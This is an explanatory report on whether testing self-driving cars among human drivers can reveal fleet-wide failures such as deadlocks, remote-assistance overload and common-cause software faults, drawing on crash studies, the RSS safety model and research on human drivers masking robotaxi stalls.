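# Whether testing self-driving cars among human drivers can reveal failures of whole fleets

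## How self-driving cars are tested and what a fleet failure is

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software, together called an automated driving system, to drive without a human. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. For most of their history, self-driving cars have been rare in traffic, with a handful of test vehicles among thousands of human drivers. Most of what engineers and regulators know about the cars' safety comes from that setting.

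Operators in the United States and China now run fleets of thousands of cars, which meet at junctions, queue behind one another and rely on the same software and remote staff. These conditions make fleet failures possible, meaning failures that can occur only with several automated cars or that affect many of them at once.

### The stages of testing

Developers usually take a driving system through five stages: simulation, a closed track, public roads with a safety driver, the same roads with nobody at the wheel, and paid service. The stages overlap, since engineers keep simulating new software long after a service opens.

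In simulation, the driving software controls a car on a virtual street. Engineers set up a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and check whether the car hits anything or breaks a traffic law. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as cheaper than field tests and as the only workable way to test conditions too rare or too dangerous to reproduce on a road. Usually, only one car in the scene runs the driving software. The other vehicles and the pedestrians are scripted to follow a fixed path or a few simple rules. Tests with several automated cars in one scene exist but are uncommon.

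In closed-track tests, engineers expose a real car to staged hazards, such as a dummy crossing the road or a professional driver braking hard in front of it. They check whether the sensors detect the hazard in time and whether the brakes and steering respond as the simulation predicted. These tests, too, normally involve one automated car, surrounded by props and hired drivers.

Testing on public roads exposes self-driving cars to situations that nobody thought to script. At first a safety driver sits behind the wheel, and testers mainly measure how often and why that person has to take over. Operators then remove the safety driver to test whether the car can finish every trip, or abandon one safely, with no one inside to take over. Paid service adds passengers, kerbside pick-ups and far more miles, enough for operators to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. At all three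 stages, most of the surrounding cars have had human drivers, because nearly all cars do.

California law requires manufacturers to test self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For ordinary cars, each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, the software and the operations that support them are safe. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), puts the total before driverless commercial deployment at 100,000 miles or more.

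These rules measure testing in miles. One car driving 140 miles a day would complete a phase in about a year. Ten cars driving at the same rate in ten different districts would complete it in five or six weeks, and no two of them would ever have to meet. The DMV has powers over whole fleets. It can cap a company's fleet size for safety reasons, and a company must direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. But these powers apply to cars already on the street, and a company does not have to demonstrate anything about a large fleet before operating one.

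Elsewhere the order is looser, and one company can be at different stages in different cities. In July 2026 Baidu (2026), the Chinese technology company behind the robotaxi service Apollo Go, announced road tests in London with safety operators on board, within days of starting a fully driverless trial in Hong Kong. In Dubai, Baidu (2026) reported in August, Apollo Go received a permit for driverless testing in January and was offering commercial driverless rides by March. Its Chinese rival Pony.ai opened a service in Zagreb in April 2026 and moved to fully driverless test rides, with invited passengers, only in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*

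Operators tend to report the results as a rate per distance. Baidu, for example, reports about one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres for its driverless cars up to the end of June 2026. A rate is a sensible measure of crashes that involve one robotaxi, but a poor measure of fleet failures, because it doesn't show when and where the events happened. Fifty robotaxis that stall on fifty different nights produce the same rate as fifty that stall on one street at rush hour, though only the second group would block an ambulance.

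### Remote assistance and the minimal risk condition

A driverless car has two fallbacks for a situation that its software cannot resolve.

One is remote assistance, in which staff respond to requests from the car, usually without steering it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calls its team "fleet response", according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. A dark traffic light is a typical case. Waymo's cars treat it as a four-way stop, but occasionally a car first sends a person a request for confirmation. The company introduced these confirmations early in its deployment and has since said that it is refining them to fit its present scale. Checks that are easy to handle for a hundred cars can become a heavy burden when the fleet grows to several thousand.

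What the remote staff can do varies by operator. Some only answer questions, while others can take direct control, and California's new rules set separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Where the staff only advise, the driving system still controls how the car moves and may reject all their suggestions. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and thinks it deserves more attention.

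The other fallback is the minimal risk condition, a stopped, stable state that a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip, such as being pulled over at the kerb with its hazard lights on. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard for which stops qualify. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance belongs at level 4, where the system needs no human to take over. If the car just pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where a human has to be ready to take over.

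The choice of label matters for fleets because whether a stop is low-risk depends on how many other cars are stopping at the same time. One robotaxi stopped in the right-hand lane is a nuisance, but traffic can flow around it. If thirty stop along the same avenue, each may count as safely stopped even though together they block the avenue. Smith makes a related point about remote assistance: clearing a jam of robotaxis may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult for an operator whose system handles every car as an independent case.

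### Three kinds of fleet failure

An *interaction failure* comes from automated cars reacting to one another. Suppose four robotaxis reach a four-way stop at the same moment, one from each side, and each gives way to the car on its right. Each car has another on its right, so none of them moves. This is a deadlock, a circle of vehicles in which each waits for the next. The junction would clear if an impatient human were driving any of the four cars, because that driver would go first.

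A *shared-resource overload* happens when many cars need the same limited resource at once, such as remote staff or network capacity. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis sends one request every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. That is 500 minutes of work an hour, which nine people can just about handle. If a marathon closes streets all over the city and every car sends ten requests an hour, the work rises to 10,000 minutes an hour, enough for 167 people. With only thirty on shift, the queue grows for as long as the closures last, and the cars wait in the road. A test fleet of ten cars on the same day would keep fewer than two people busy, so its engineers would have no reason to suspect a problem. This calculation also leaves out the effect of handling the queue poorly, which Smith notes can produce spiralling delays, worse than the shortage of staff alone would cause.

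In a *common-cause failure*, one fault or event disables many cars at once, without the cars reacting to one another. For example, an overnight map update might wrongly list a main bridge as closed. The next morning, every robotaxi that approached the bridge would stop short of it, even if there were no other cars on the road.

Self-driving fleets are unusually vulnerable to failures with a common cause because their cars run nearly identical software. When a maker of ordinary cars recalls a model, the cause is often a bad batch of parts that only some of the vehicles have. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the 1,212 recalled vehicles had the software defect.

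A shared fault becomes a common-cause failure only when a trigger reaches many cars at the same time, as the map update does on the imaginary bridge. By contrast, Waymo recorded eleven cases of robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, eight over five weeks and three on one day in November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The recall covered thousands of cars, but the fault surfaced in only a few, and ordinary driving by single cars was enough to reveal it.

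The kind of failure determines what a test must contain. Only interaction failures strictly require automated cars that react to one another, so a test for them needs at least two cars, each controlled by its own driving system. Overload depends on the volume of requests, so an operator could test for it by flooding its real remote staff with artificial requests while every car stayed in the depot. One car may be enough to test for a common-cause failure, provided that the testers think of the right fault and impose it, by cutting the network connection or loading the bad map. Such a test would show that the car stops, but not what happens to a district when two hundred cars stop there.

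One kind of fleet failure can also cause another. For example, the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 produced a backlog of requests and left some robotaxis blocking others.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet size, but its recalls give a usable count. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company identified the vehicles to recall by their software and by whether they can drive without a human. A recall of the whole fleet therefore gives a close count of its driverless cars. The count was 1,212 in the May 2025 report. By December it was 3,067, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and NHTSA (2026) recorded 3,871 in June 2026. The latest figure is 4,488, which the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Waymo отзывает в США почти 4,5 тысячи автоматизированных автомобилей*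 (2026) on 24 November, from an NHTSA release.

That is a 3.7-fold increase in a year and a half. The comparison is rough, since the earlier recalls covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system and the newest one includes the sixth, but the growth itself is hardly in doubt. In October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and the news site Semafor reported plans for 8,000 cars by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, as Rodrigo Ramirez wrote in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Such plans are often delayed.

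Waymo's cars are spread very unevenly across cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown, dated 1 September 2026, that puts more than 1,200 of them in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and over 300 in Austin. Atlanta and Miami have more than 200 each, while San Antonio and Denver have only dozens. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo halted freeway driving across the United States in November, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. If anything, the halt concentrates the fleet further on ordinary city streets.

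In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 in 20 cities worldwide by the end of the year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*. Its operating area in Guangzhou now covers more than 1,000 continuous square kilometres. It also runs cars in Shanghai's Pudong district and has begun deployments in Hangzhou, Chongqing and the Hengqin area of Zhuhai.

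Baidu (2026) reported in its results of 16 November that Apollo Go covered 30 cities worldwide as of October, with Shenzhen among its largest markets, and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. It did not give the number of cars. If a robotaxi drives 200 to 300 kilometres a day, which is a guess, the third-quarter distance would take about 1,200 to 1,900 cars.

### The question

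If each self-driving car failed independently of the others, ten times as many cars would have ten times as many incidents, the rate per mile would stay the same, and a test with few cars would be a fair sample of a future with many. Fleet failures break this assumption. The rate of interaction failures may depend on the automated share, the fraction of vehicles in a given stretch of traffic that are automated. Overload depends on how many cars share one pool of staff or one network, even if no two of them are ever on the same street. When failures have a common cause, the rate may not change, but the damage from a single event grows with the fleet. The question is therefore how much tests on streets with few automated cars can show about streets with many.

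## Three views of what road testing can show

Answers to that question fall into roughly three camps. The first holds that road testing is enough if fleets grow in steps. The second holds that human traffic hides fleet failures, so tests with several automated cars must come before fleets grow. The third doubts that any advance test will find all the failures, and would rely on monitoring, emergency plans and limits on fleet size. Few authors defend one of these positions outright. Most of the arguments come from related work on crash statistics, safe following distances, interacting AI systems and the law of automated driving.

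### Growing the fleet in steps

A company that expands gradually starts with a few dozen cars, fixes what goes wrong and then adds more. With each addition, its cars meet slightly more often. If two robotaxis can get stuck facing each other in a narrow street, this will probably first happen while the fleet is small. Someone drives out to move them, the engineers change the software, and the next hundred cars arrive with the fix. The company doesn't have to predict which situations will cause trouble, because it finds them on real streets.

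Waymo has made similar claims, though about crashes in new cities rather than about many robotaxis on one street. In June 2026 it wrote that its safety performance "remained robust" in Atlanta even though the operating environment had changed substantially. Its safety data page describes a cycle in which Waymo judges whether software is safe enough before releasing it, checks that judgement against crash data from the street, and, if the results are good, becomes more confident that the next expansion will turn out similarly.

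Automated cars should also be easier to share the road with than human drivers. They don't drink or text, and a company knows how hard its own cars can brake. Crash data give this argument some support. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) sorted two-vehicle rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in about 50 million miles, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate only 40 percent below that for human-driven cars, and this difference could be due to chance. If most of the remaining danger comes from the driver behind, replacing that driver with a second robotaxi should reduce it.

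It ought to help with crashes, anyway. Cars that predict one another perfectly can still deadlock.

Another argument for growth is that waiting can do harm. Waymo points to modelling by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which deploying cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. By this reasoning, a city that holds a fleet back while engineers look for rare jams would accept ordinary crashes that the robotaxis might have prevented. The strength of this argument depends on how good the robotaxis' crash record is.

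### The crash record and what it measures

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order, and the mileage from the company. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and traffic volumes, matched to Waymo's driving by location, road type and vehicle type. They sorted the crashes into eleven types.

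Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those involving an injury were 96 percent less frequent than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent, and those that set off an airbag were 91 percent less frequent. Waymo also had significantly lower rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and of single-vehicle and secondary crashes involving an injury. It did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven groups.

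Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, using much the same method but without a new peer review. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. At intersections the reduction was still 96 percent. Nearly four-fifths of those miles came after the period that Kusano and colleagues studied, while the fleet was growing fast. If more robotaxis had made intersections more dangerous, the reduction there should have shrunk, but it did not. For crashes, this is evidence in favor of growing fleets in steps.

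Most of this evidence comes from Waymo's own research, but Teoh and his co-authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read the narrative of every crash that robotaxi companies had reported from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met that standard. Using it, they estimated that Waymo's driverless crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their paper is a preprint under submission, and they warn that the result may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to launch. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports and compares the mix of crash types instead of rates. Its findings are consistent with the Waymo studies.

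San Francisco is the obvious place to look for harm from crowding, because Waymo has more cars there than anywhere else. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco, against 76 percent in Phoenix. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show the opposite order, with reductions of 90 percent in San Francisco, the most in any of its cities, and 71 percent in Phoenix. But the studies define a crash differently and use different benchmarks, and the IIHS figure for San Francisco is based on just 25 crashes, so neither result is good evidence for or against harm from crowding.

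All these studies measure crashes per mile at a time when automated cars drove a tiny share of the miles. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues examined, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles and driverless Waymos about 50 million, or roughly one mile in 4,400. The share must have been much higher on Waymo's busiest streets, and it has risen since. Still, almost every vehicle these cars avoided hitting had a human driver.

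Crash counts also leave out failures that don't cause a collision. Waymo counts a car that stops unexpectedly in the road only if a collision follows, so a robotaxi that delays a fire engine without touching it is not counted. Collisions between robotaxis do count. Waymo notes that a larger fleet makes it more likely that one crash will involve several automated cars, and gives this as a statistical reason for counting crashed vehicles instead of injured people. Such collisions have already happened with small fleets. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise robotaxis in the spring of 2023, when General Motors owned the company.

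### A proof that no car will hit another

Crash statistics can't cover streets where most cars are automated, because hardly any such streets exist, but a mathematical proof could. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed such a proof in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), using a model they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

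"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that mileage is an impractical way to prove safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 miles an hour, a company would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, and 30 billion to show that they are a thousand times safer. It would have to start again after any change to the planning software. The paper therefore proposes rules of driving from which safety would follow by logic.

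The rules formalise the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, must give right of way instead of taking it, must be careful where visibility is poor, and must avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. Each rule becomes a formula plus a required reaction. The simplest covers one car following another in a single lane. The following car must keep at least this distance:

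d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

The following car's speed is v, and the speed of the car in front is u. The following car takes time t to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while stopping. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

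Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The follower takes one second to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4, while the leader brakes at 8. The follower covers 16 metres before it brakes and 36 while braking. The leader stops within 14 metres, so the safe gap is 38 metres. If the follower is instead a robotaxi that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the leader, the safe gap drops below 4 metres. A street full of automated cars is attractive because traffic can be both dense and safe once each car can rely on the others.

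A gap smaller than d is dangerous. The follower may then accelerate at no more than a during its response time, after which it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not start. The proof is by induction. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe. From that moment, the required braking leads either to a safe gap or to a full stop, and by the definition of d no collision happens before then. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous moment.

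The argument extends in principle to any number of neighbouring cars, because a car works out its duty towards each one separately and obeys the strictest limit, which also satisfies the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that "utopia is possible", meaning that there will be no accidents if every road user keeps to the assumptions and reacts as required. They prove this first for a single lane and claim it also for lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports that the single-lane case was checked with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and confirms that no collisions occur.

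For collisions between automated cars, this is a better argument than any number of miles among human drivers. But it guarantees only that the cars don't hit each other, which is also true of a fleet that never leaves the depot. Computer scientists would call this a safety guarantee, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, as distinct from a liveness guarantee, meaning that something good eventually does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do care about progress. They want driving that is "useful", by which they mean agile enough not to block traffic, and they reject rules so cautious that a car could never change lanes. But they pursue usefulness through their choice of rules and numbers, and it does not follow from the theorem. Robotaxis could stay deadlocked indefinitely without violating the guarantee.

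The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is, and covers only planning, the choice of what to do next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, and propose at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They set aside hardware faults and software bugs, which other engineering standards cover. This division is reasonable for one car, but in a fleet it leaves out common-cause failures. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states that the guarantee also requires the car to start in a safe state, which may not be true of a robotaxi that reboots halfway across a junction.

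Finally, the cars have to be built around the same numbers. In the second example, the robotaxi's gap was based on the car ahead braking at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If another company's car brakes at 10, it stops almost 3 metres sooner, and in the worst case the robotaxi, with a gap of less than 4 metres, hits it. Assuming harder braking is safer but requires larger gaps, until traffic no longer flows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. A company can verify its own cars but not a rival's, yet the guarantee needs everyone to comply, as the follow-up paper *Vision Zero* (2019) acknowledges. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) likewise notes that the constraints apply to all traffic participants, not only the car under study.

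### Testing the cars together first

Supporters of expanding fleets in stages expect problems to appear early and on a small scale. Opponents think a fleet can look flawless until it fails.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the clearest model of a failure that no system could trigger alone. His paper is general theory about AI systems that act in a shared environment, and he does not discuss road tests. In his model of "catastrophic threshold failure", each agent controls one quantity and sees only that quantity. The shared outcome equals a starting value plus the sum of these quantities if the sum is at or below a limit T. If the sum is above T, the outcome equals the starting value minus the sum.

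For example, a street might have five spaces at the kerb and be worth 10 to the city before any robotaxi arrives. Each robotaxi that stops there serves one passenger, so each contributes 1 and T is 5. The outcome rises by 1 with each robotaxi, reaching 15 with five. The sixth finds no space and stops in the traffic lane, and the outcome falls to 4. An engineer extrapolating from the first five results would have predicted 16. The sixth car still picked up its passenger, so judged individually it did as well as the others.

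Adding the sixth car was no bigger a step than adding the second. In this model, small steps limit how far the fleet overshoots but give no warning.

Manheim's model has no human drivers, but they are easy to add, and they make the failure harder to detect. Suppose ten vehicles want to stop in that street at once, and the human drivers take whatever spaces the robotaxis leave or else go round the block. With one, three or five robotaxis among the ten, five vehicles stop and traffic flows. With six, the street jams. Tests at an automated share of 10, 30 and 50 percent would all have found no problem, because the human drivers were making room. This is called masking, and if it is common, a good record in human traffic partly reflects how accommodating the human drivers are.

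The software may face a further difficulty on a street with few human drivers. Manheim points out that a learned model is more likely to be inaccurate in conditions far from its training data. Driving software that predicts what other cars will do has learned this mostly from human drivers, so a street where most other cars are automated differs from its training data, even if the kerbs and traffic lights are the same.

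The threshold model fits remote assistance best, where many small requests add up against a fixed number of staff. It fits deadlocks and bad maps less well, because a deadlock depends on which vehicles are waiting for which others, not on a total, and a bad map can cause failures without anything adding up. Two of Manheim's assumptions are also open to challenge. The first is that failure comes suddenly at a limit. Many real systems show strain earlier, and remote staff would take longer to answer before the queue grew out of control, which an attentive operator would notice. The second is that agents can't see one another's contributions, whereas a robotaxi company knows where all its cars are. This assumption is more realistic across companies, since Waymo can't see how many cars a competitor is about to send to the same stadium.

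The San Francisco blackout nonetheless provides evidence against trusting small trials. Waymo later acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the confirmation checks behind its backlog of requests had been effective in smaller outages.

The remedy, then, is to put several driving systems into one scene before the fleet grows, on a track or more cheaply in simulation, as Cavaleri and colleagues do. Manheim thinks designers can avoid these failures if they anticipate them, but will find them harder to deal with if they wait, because little short of a recall may help once the systems are in use. Robotaxi companies are better placed than most to fix such failures late, since they can update a whole fleet's software, but they must first know what to change.

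Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to this remedy because they distrust simulators. Suppose a simulator exactly reproduces the accident rate of one driving policy. Engineers then change the policy, and the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulator doesn't model how people react to that behavior, it will miss the resulting accidents. The researchers think validating such a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. They also say that people take their driving test on real roads because that is the only place an examiner can judge how they deal with others.

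The objection is weaker for automated cars that meet each other. The simulator is untrustworthy because it has to imitate people, but in a scene with four robotaxis from one company, it can run the actual software in every car. It still has to model the sensors, brakes and communication delays accurately, which is hard. In mixed traffic, it still has to imitate human drivers, and it has to imitate a competitor's cars if the competitor won't share its software.

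### Limits, monitoring and emergency plans

Even with perfect simulators, there may be too much to test. Suppose four companies share a city and each has two software versions on the road. That makes eight driving systems and 330 possible line-ups of four cars at a four-way stop, without counting which way each car will turn. When one company replaces one version, 120 of those line-ups become new. Most of them will behave alike, so testers can sample. But a sample finds the failures that are common or that somebody had in mind, and can miss others. Manheim himself says that people often discover a limit of this sort only when the system breaks, which makes it hard to test for in advance.

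If some failures will reach the street regardless of testing, it makes sense to keep them small and short. Fleet limits, stopping rules, close monitoring, and plans that assume the worst case are ways to do this.

Smith has made the argument about planning most fully. He and Matt Wansley called for emergency plans that address several problems together: drastic changes in the driving environment, loss of communications, more requests than remote assistants and retrieval crews can handle, automated cars obstructing the road, and a population that has come to depend on them. He also cites a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, which in late 2024 recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans". The committee wanted an analysis of how well transport would work in an evacuation if skills or labour had been lost. In a city where most people ride in robotaxis, officials could not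 rely on all residents to drive themselves out.

Smith's sharpest point is that treating each automated vehicle "as independent rather than as part of a broader system" may make jams hard to clear. He was speculating about Waymo and had not asked the company how its communications were set up. The general point does not depend on that speculation, because developers train cars, test them and measure their crashes individually, and may never assign anyone to ask what two hundred of them should do together. In Manheim's terms, such an operator could see the sum but has built a system that monitors only the parts.

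Smith would also involve local officials and first responders in planning. He says local officials are often among the best informed and least empowered people in this field, and first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin effectively subsidise the companies with their time. He wants Waymo to explain after each incident what happened, what it still doesn't know and when it has put a remedy in place. Smith calls the conditions of the blackout unusual but foreseeable, and engineers can usually rehearse conditions that planners can foresee. His argument therefore supports testing whole fleets in advance as well as planning for when the tests fall short.

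Monitoring is currently the weak point of this position. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who considers the federal data too poor for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents and then read each narrative, a method they call unsustainable. Only Waymo publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask every company for monthly mileage by location. They also ask for an identifier that links all reports on the same crash, because a crash can involve several automated cars.

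Better crash data would still leave out jams and stalls without a collision. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, which makes comparison with human drivers easier. The change might also remove some early signs of trouble, since a scrape at walking pace between two robotaxis from the same fleet may no longer have to be reported.

The other drawback of this approach is that an unforeseen failure first affects the public, and a limit low enough to make it harmless may also keep many safe cars off the road.

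### Where the views part

How much road testing can show depends largely on whether human drivers mask odd behaviour by automated cars. If they seldom do, a robotaxi that hesitates too long at a junction will cause trouble among human drivers as well as among other robotaxis. Engineers will find the problem in their logs, and expanding the fleet in steps will give early warning of wider failures. If human drivers routinely wave such cars through or steer around them, engineers can learn much less from clean logs. They should be able to detect masking, for example by checking whether human drivers brake, swerve or give up their turn more often near automated cars.

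What road testing can show also depends on how often automated cars meet one another. Even if nobody masks a failure, miles without such meetings provide no information about deadlocks between automated cars. The case for gradual growth depends on these meetings happening often enough for engineers to learn from them while the fleet is still small.

People also disagree about whether cars that are safe individually can fail together. RSS gives a reason to think they need not collide, provided that they perceive correctly and share the same assumptions. It gives no reason to think they can avoid deadlocks or queues, so that question needs evidence from lines of automated cars and from junctions where they meet.

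Someone who trusts simulation will want multi-vehicle tests before any expansion, while someone who doesn't has to rely on road testing, either in small steps or within firm limits. A sceptic should treat a simulated deadlock as strong evidence if engineers can reproduce it on a track with real cars. If it disappears when they change the simulated sensor delay by a tenth of a second, it is probably an artefact.

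## Whether human drivers cover for odd behaviour

The argument for testing automated cars together before fleets grow depends heavily on how much human drivers mask the cars' odd behaviour. This masking is easiest to understand on a street where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one vehicle at a time.

A robotaxi and a delivery van approach the gap from opposite ends. The robotaxi's software can't predict whether the van will give way, so the car slows down and stops ten metres short. The van driver waits a moment, flashes his headlights, gets no reaction and drives through. The robotaxi then carries on, and its log records a completed trip with no contact, no call for help and a six-second delay.

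If a second robotaxi with the same software took the van's place, it would also stop ten metres short. If the software makes a car set off once the other vehicle has stood still for three seconds, both cars would set off together, detect each other moving and stop again. They could repeat this for as long as their timing stayed the same. The van driver ended the first meeting because he was unwilling to wait as long as the robotaxi would and could guess what was wrong with it.

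The log still records the six-second delay, so the evidence survives even when a human driver covers for the car. But a fleet produces thousands of delays that long, nearly all of them harmless, and the length of a delay doesn't show whether the car or a human driver ended it.

### Cars that stop in traffic

Video provides the most direct evidence that people cover for automated cars. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars. Their main finding, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), was that the cars had trouble yielding, often failing to recognise when to stop and when somebody was stopping for them.

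In one clip, a family of four waits at the kerb of a residential street to cross. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. When the family steps into the road, the car starts moving too. They jump back onto the pavement, so there is no collision to report.

In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, the researchers write that the cars' most common response to anything unusual was to stop. Sometimes the cars stopped for a slightly misplaced traffic cone, or for another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. People settle such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, add that a halt confuses others because they can't tell whether the car is yielding. The car seems to wait, then moves just as the other driver does, and both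 get stuck for a moment.

A study of cleaning robots in an airport borrows the term "accommodation work" from research on delivery robots. It means the effort that bystanders put into clearing a path or adjusting their own movements. In Tallinn, passers-by freed delivery robots that were stuck in the snow. An operator that tracked only completed deliveries would have counted these deliveries as successes.

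The videos can't show how common any of this is, because enthusiasts upload what they find worth watching. The footage also dates from 2023 or earlier.

For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people who regularly shared the road with driverless cars in US cities. Of these, 27 described cars stopping or getting stuck, 17 said they waited and let the car pass, and 10 said they sped up to overtake. Another 10 described people taking advantage of the cars, for instance by cutting them off. These figures count the people who mentioned each behaviour in a 45-minute interview, not how often it happened per encounter. The journal received the manuscript in April 2024, so the interviews describe an earlier generation of cars. Still, drivers who wait or overtake would keep a stall out of the record.

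Some stalls are too disruptive for other drivers to hide. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) uses public records to collect incidents in which stopped automated cars blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews. A fire engine may have to get through a blocked street, even where a commuter could turn round and take another.

### Who hits whom from behind

A car that brakes for no visible reason relies on the driver behind to brake as well. If following drivers often failed to do so, automated cars would be rear-ended unusually often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* recounts a study by Favarò and colleagues of California's crash reports from September 2014 to March 2017. Most were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated car, usually while the automated car was stationary or nearly so. These early figures seemed to fit the pattern but could not show whether it was abnormal,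 because California required reports of even trivial contact, which human drivers seldom report.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* adds a comparison with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024 that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1.

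A ratio this lopsided could mean that the cars brake oddly or that they rarely hit anyone. The insurance institute's crash rates suggest the second, which is enough to explain the ratio without odd braking. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars hit others 91 percent less often and were hit 40 percent less often. This gives a ratio of 0.09 to 0.60, or 0.15, close to the one above.

Some weak evidence points the other way. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the peer-reviewed Waymo study by Kusano and colleagues, crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind increased slightly in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 14 percent of crashes with a stationary automated car were serious enough that they might have been reported to the police, compared with 43 percent at speeds of 11 to 44 mph. If odd stops mostly cause minor collisions, a comparison limited to reportable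 crashes will miss many of them.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also tests the braking explanation by measuring how often the automated car was stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52 percent of automated cars were stationary, compared with 65 percent of human-driven ones, so automated cars were not unusually likely to be standing still. However, this test misses cars that were still braking hard when the follower hit them. In junction crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, 20 percent of automated cars were stationary, compared with 0.4 percent of human-driven ones. The automated cars may have stopped to avoid the crash or stopped where nobody expected them to, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

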